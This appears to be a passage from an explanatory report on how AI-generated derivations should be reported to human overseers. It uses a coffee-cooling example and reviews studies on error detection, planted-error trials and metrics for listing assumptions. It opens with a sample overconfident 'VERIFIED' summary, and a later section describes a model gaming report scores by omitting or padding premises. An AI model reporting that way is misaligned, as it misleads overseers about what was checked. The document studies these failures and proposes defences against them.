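> VERIFIED. The coffee stays above 60 °C for 22 minutes, so it will still be hot enough after the meeting. Software has verified every algebraic step, the result has a Lean proof, and two AI agents independently derived the formula. Standard assumptions apply.

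Each statement about the checks is accurate or nearly accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The sounder report below uses the ledger's entries and assumes, as before, that D1 to N1 have passed their own checks. It lists A7 first, which suits an expert with ten minutes.

> The derivation does not settle whether the coffee will be above 60 °C after 20 minutes. It gives a cooling time of about 22 minutes for a 250 mL cup, but an error in either A7 or A6 could bring the time below 20. Four premises need a decision. A7 is that the cup loses 25 W per m² for each degree above the room, at every coffee temperature. A reviewer accepted this, but measurements on open cups contradict it. If the loss per degree falls by a third during cooling, the time is about 28 minutes if 25 W describes the coffee at 90 °C, and about 18 if it describes the coffee at 60 °C. The other three are unchecked.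 A6 is that no heat leaves through the base; if the base loses heat as the side does, the time is about 17 minutes. A2 is that the coffee has one temperature throughout; if it forms warm and cool layers, there is no single cooling time. A4 is that coffee stores heat as water does; an error of 1 per cent here changes the time by 1 per cent. A reviewer also accepted that the room is at 20 °C (A1), the cup has a radius of 4 cm (A3), and the mug stores no heat (A5). In a room at 25 °C the time is about 25 minutes, and with a 300-gram ceramic mug that starts at 90 °C, it is about 28. Another model, named in the ledger, read the cooling equation (D1) and the premises it cites, and reported no error. Computer algebra confirmed the solution (D2) and the formula for the time (D4), for positive, constant C and G. D3 cites a theorem that rules out other solutions, and the ledger records a comparison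 of its conditions with this equation. Lean proved that the time lies between 18 and 35 minutes under the agent's assumptions, and a script repeated the arithmetic behind the 22-minute figure (N1). The algebra, the Lean proof and the script would all have passed even if A7 or A6 were false. Filling this cup with coffee at 90 °C, in the room where the meeting will be, and measuring its temperature after 20 minutes would settle the question.

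The rewritten report leaves out the agreement between the two agents because that agreement is not evidence for A7. The report is also much longer than the original, so it may go unread.

### When there are too many warnings

People ignore warnings that appear too often. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alert did not matter for that patient. But a doctor who dismisses many irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters. Readers of a physics report could likewise learn to ignore its warnings if it included ones about surface tension and reabsorbed air.

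Making people think before they accept AI advice also has a drawback. Islam and colleagues cite earlier research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which interfaces that did this reduced overreliance, but people rated them as less useful. Islam and colleagues suggest saving the more demanding checkpoints for stages where an error would do the most harm. At those stages, a person might have to open a cited source or check a particular claim against the evidence instead of pressing "approve".

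For a derivation, this means giving a separate line only to each open premise that could change the decision, and stating what would happen if it were false. An overseer can act on "The time is about 17 minutes if the base loses heat" but not on "results may vary". The remaining open premises can share one line, as long as it names them and gives their status. If the report left them out, readers might assume that someone had cleared them. For the 20-minute meeting, A6 and A7 each need a line, but A4 can go in the shared one, since coffee would have to store about 10 per cent less heat than water before the time fell below 20 minutes.

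## Testing whether the report is complete

The rewritten coffee report lists seven premises, A1 to A7, but a reader cannot tell from it whether any are missing. For instance, the 22-minute figure also depends on nobody adding cold milk. A report can be good or poor whether or not the derivation it describes is sound, so the reporting method needs its own test.

### Three measures

Let A be the set of assumptions the result really depends on, and L the set of items the report lists. Let M be the set of items that, if false, would change the result by more than the overseer can tolerate. Then

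coverage = |L ∩ A| / |A|

relevance = |L ∩ M| / |L|

The bars count the items in a set, and ∩ selects the items that two sets share. The third measure concerns the people who read the report. It uses planted errors, which a tester inserts on purpose:

catch rate = planted errors caught / planted errors shown

benefit = catch rate with the report − catch rate without it

The Claude agent's summary listed four of the seven coffee assumptions in the ledger, so its coverage was 57 per cent, or 50 per cent if the milk counts as an eighth assumption. With a tolerance of two minutes, the summary's relevance was 100 per cent, because a plausible error in any of the four could change the cooling time by more than that. The ledger's relevance is six out of seven, or 86 per cent, because a plausible error in A4 would change the time by much less than two minutes.

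Testing whether a report misses mistakes takes different evidence from testing whether the mistakes it lists are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2 per cent. This could not show how many mistakes the checker had missed, so the researchers also inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the checker found 60 per cent of them.

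### Scoring a list of assumptions

Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, proposes testing coverage directly. The tester gives a system a published derivation, preferably one too new for the system to have seen, and asks it to list every assumption behind the derivation. The tester then marks whether each assumption extracted from the paper is on the system's list.

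Abram acknowledges that the complete list is arguably infinite. Papers leave out what their readers take for granted, and filling the gaps takes experts a lot of work. Obvious items also inflate the score. Suppose the answer key for the coffee contains A1 to A7 and 13 items that anyone would think of, such as "coffee is a liquid". A system that lists four of the seven and all 13 obvious items scores 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, but misses A2, A4 and A6.

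Abram would fix this by giving non-obvious assumptions more weight. If each obvious item counts for a tenth of a point, the score falls to (4 + 1.3)/(7 + 1.3), or 64 per cent. Someone then has to decide what is obvious, for example by asking several experts for their own lists and weighting each item that matters by the share of experts who missed it.

Separate lists also give a rough idea of how many assumptions everyone missed. If one expert finds six assumptions, another finds five, and four appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5/4 = 7.5. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. Together the experts found seven, so perhaps one is still missing. But the estimate is too low if both experts tend to notice the same things, which is likely if they had the same training.

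Abram's feasibility study tried out a different test, on suggestions for future research, so there are no scores yet for listing assumptions.

### What PHYRD could supply

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, PHYRD, from records that such a test could use. They turn each source paper into a graph

G = (V, E, Π)

where V contains the formulas and premises, E contains the links between them and the conditions on each link, and Π gives the place in the paper where each item appears. They keep results the paper states separate from dependencies they inferred, since an equation's position on the page does not prove where it came from.

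For tasks that change a published theory, the task writers record which premises change and which stay fixed, then work out which of the original arguments still hold. Each step of the reference solution lists its premises, output and dependencies. A solver who sees only the problem statement then attempts the problem, and any disagreement with the reference solution may reveal an error in it.

Testers could use these records as a partial answer key for coverage and as a source of realistic errors to plant. They could change a premise but leave the old argument in place, for example by taking the lid off the coffee and keeping the exponential formula.

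Errors to plant can also come from the models' own wrong answers. In one PHYRD task, each pair of three polynomials had a root in common, and a model concluded from this that all three shared one. This doesn't follow. If the first has roots at 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the second at 1 and 1/4, and the third at 1/2 and 1/4, every pair shares a root but no root belongs to all three.

PHYRD is limited for this purpose because it marks conclusions rather than lists of premises, and its graphs contain only the premises that somebody found. Of its 106 problems, 59 come from high-energy physics, so a test built on it would be less informative about other fields.

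### What completed trials have found

The nearest completed trials did not use physics derivations. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. People noticed missing steps much less often than contradictions.

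*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) has the design closest to a test of ledgers. Fifty people looked for injected errors in short AI solutions laid out in six formats. They did best with a plain step-by-step solution. Slightly more of them preferred a format that set out a plan first, but they located only 57.1 per cent of the errors with it. When the solution split the problem into subproblems, they did nearly as well at finding errors as with the plain format but raised more false alarms. Each person judged each format only once, so the difference in false alarms is roughly two cases against five, which is weak evidence that the formats differ.

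In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave 119 inexperienced reviewers a short training course and an online tool for checking, item by item, whether a clinical trial manuscript contained the required information. They then compared the results with the journals' usual peer review of the same manuscripts.

| Study | Condition | Faults caught | Sound items wrongly flagged |
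|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Missing step | 39.4% | 15.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Contradiction | 69.0% | 15.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Plain step-by-step solution | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | Split into subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Item-by-item tool | 86% | 39% |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Usual peer review | 20% | 23% |

The tool's large advantage is encouraging, but the journals' reviewers had much else to assess, and nobody had told them to look for these items. There is also no standard list of what to report for a new derivation, as there is for a clinical trial.

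Milder measures seem to do little. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a randomized trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in a test paper, and short training barely raised that number. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded in a review that emailed reminders to check reporting checklists probably have little or no effect on how complete papers are.

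Asking people about assumptions has produced conflicting results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if a step failed. The assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the what-if group, but not significantly less often than people who got no prompt. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of an accurate judgment were 0.45 times those of the group without a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, but these results do not show that it is better than no prompt.

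A ledger could even make a missing premise harder to notice. In *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people studied diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the diagram left out whole categories of causes, people, including experienced garage mechanics, were quite insensitive to the gap. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not fully allow for what was missing.

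### A trial with 20 derivations

The test uses 20 sound derivations and a faulty version of each. Ten of the faulty versions omit a premise that the argument still uses. The other ten replace a premise with one that is wrong for the case, such as a heat-loss figure for a lidded cup in a problem about an open one. Abram recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, because a flipped sign tests only the algebra.

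The errors must also be hard enough to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after a first set proved too easy for the models. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system found 70.6 per cent of 177 errors injected into astrophysics papers. A tester should therefore run current models on the faulty derivations first and replace any error they find easily, since a model would probably catch it before an overseer saw it.

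The test uses 20 physicists, and ten of them, chosen at random, get a ledger with every derivation. Everyone reads all 20 derivations, ten in a sound version and ten in a faulty one. The versions rotate among readers so that each group sees both versions of every derivation. The instruction should be "review this for correctness" rather than "find the error", because the second implies that there is one.

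Whoever compiles the ledgers must work from the version the reviewer will see, without knowing what the tester changed. A ledger written from the sound original would give the answer away. A ledger compiled blind will sometimes omit the crucial premise, and the trial has to count those cases too. If the ledger includes the premise in a share r of cases, then

catch rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where a is the catch rate when the premise is listed and b the rate when it is not. Suppose reviewers without a ledger catch 40 per cent of errors, a is 80 per cent and b is 20 per cent. The ledger then helps only if r is above one third. Below that, reviewers would do better without it.

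The trial should record the reviewer's decision as well as any errors flagged. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI system's ratings. They agreed less with ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, but they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing wrong ones (21 per cent of the time) as after seeing correct ones (17 per cent). A physicist could likewise notice a doubtful premise and accept the result anyway.

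Reading time matters too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar trial in which about 30 per cent of the AI's answers are wrong. The trial measures response time, accuracy, confidence and how often people accept an answer. If a ledger raises the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent but also raises reading time from 12 to 20 minutes per derivation, reviewers catch 1.8 errors per hour of reading faulty derivations instead of 2.0.

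A person must judge every flag that does not match the planted error, because the "sound" derivation may contain a real mistake. Automatic scoring would count a flag on that mistake as a false alarm.

### What so small a trial could detect

Each group reads 100 faulty derivations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the difference must be at least about

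2.8 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and n is the number of independent readings in each group. With n = 100 and a catch rate of 40 per cent without the ledger, close to the 39.4 per cent that Park and colleagues found for missing steps, the trial could detect a rise to about 60 per cent.

But ten readings by one person are not independent, since a careful reviewer will do well on most of them. If the correlation between one person's readings is 0.1, which is a guess, the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53. For the trial to detect a change, the catch rate would then have to rise from 40 to about 66 per cent, or the false alarm rate from 15.5 to about 39 per cent.

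A 20-person trial could detect a very large benefit, but it would probably miss a rise in false alarms from 7.7 to 20.8 per cent, the difference between the two formats in the study by Lim and colleagues. Detecting that rise would take about 42 reviewers, and detecting an increase in the catch rate from 40 to 50 per cent would take about 146. At 15 minutes per derivation, the 20-person trial would take 100 hours of physicists' time and the 146-person trial 730. The 20-person trial is best treated as a pilot, and a null result from it would not show that ledgers are useless.

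### What the score rewards

If developers train a model on one of these measures, the model may learn to improve the score without improving the report. Rewarding a short list of open premises encourages the model to leave premises out, and rewarding a long list encourages padding. Suppose seven premises matter to a result:

| Report | Coverage | Relevance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists four of the seven | 57% | 100% | 73% |
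| Lists all seven and 33 that do not matter | 100% | 18% | 30% |
| Lists all seven and three that do not matter | 100% | 70% | 82% |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relevance, 2 × coverage × relevance / (coverage + relevance), which is low if either is low. It ranks the three reports sensibly, but a model could still learn which premises the testers usually include in their answer key. The testers therefore need new derivations and newly planted errors for each round.

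Three safeguards make the report depend less on the model's cooperation. The first is to take the status labels from the checking software's logs rather than the model's account. A log proves only that a program ran, so someone must also compare the statement it tested with the one in the ledger. Zhang and colleagues keep their programs' inputs and outputs, along with hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file.

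A person or model other than the solver should also compile the report, listing the premises before seeing the solver's list and then comparing the two. A compiler that gains nothing if the derivation is accepted has less reason to omit a premise, though a model from the same family as the solver may overlook the same premises.

The last safeguard is to recheck a random sample of finished reports for missing premises. Let g be what the solver gains by omitting a premise, q the share of reports that someone rechecks, d the chance that the recheck finds the omission, and F the penalty. Omission stops paying when

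q × d × F > g

If someone rechecks a tenth of the reports and finds 39 per cent of the omissions in them, the penalty for a detected omission has to be about 25 times the gain from an undetected one. A penalty that large could push the model to pad its reports with irrelevant items, so those need to be penalized too. None of the trials above tested how models respond to such rewards.

### An acceptance procedure

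An overseer with a result to accept or reject can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result, and how large an error would change it.
2. Before opening the ledger, list the premises you would expect. Ask about any that the ledger lacks.
3. Confirm that each pass comes from a software log and that the log matches the exact statement in the ledger.
4. For each open premise that could change the decision, accept it, reject it or ask for a measurement.
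5. Have someone other than the solver recheck a random sample of the remaining entries.
6. If a reviewer objects to a step, compare the formula the reviewer read with the original. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns that a criticism can be mathematically sound but rest on a corrupted copy of the formula.
7. Accept the result, accept it on named conditions, or send it back. If a premise that could change the decision is still undecided, send it back.
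8. Sign a note stating what you examined, what help you had and what you remain unsure of.
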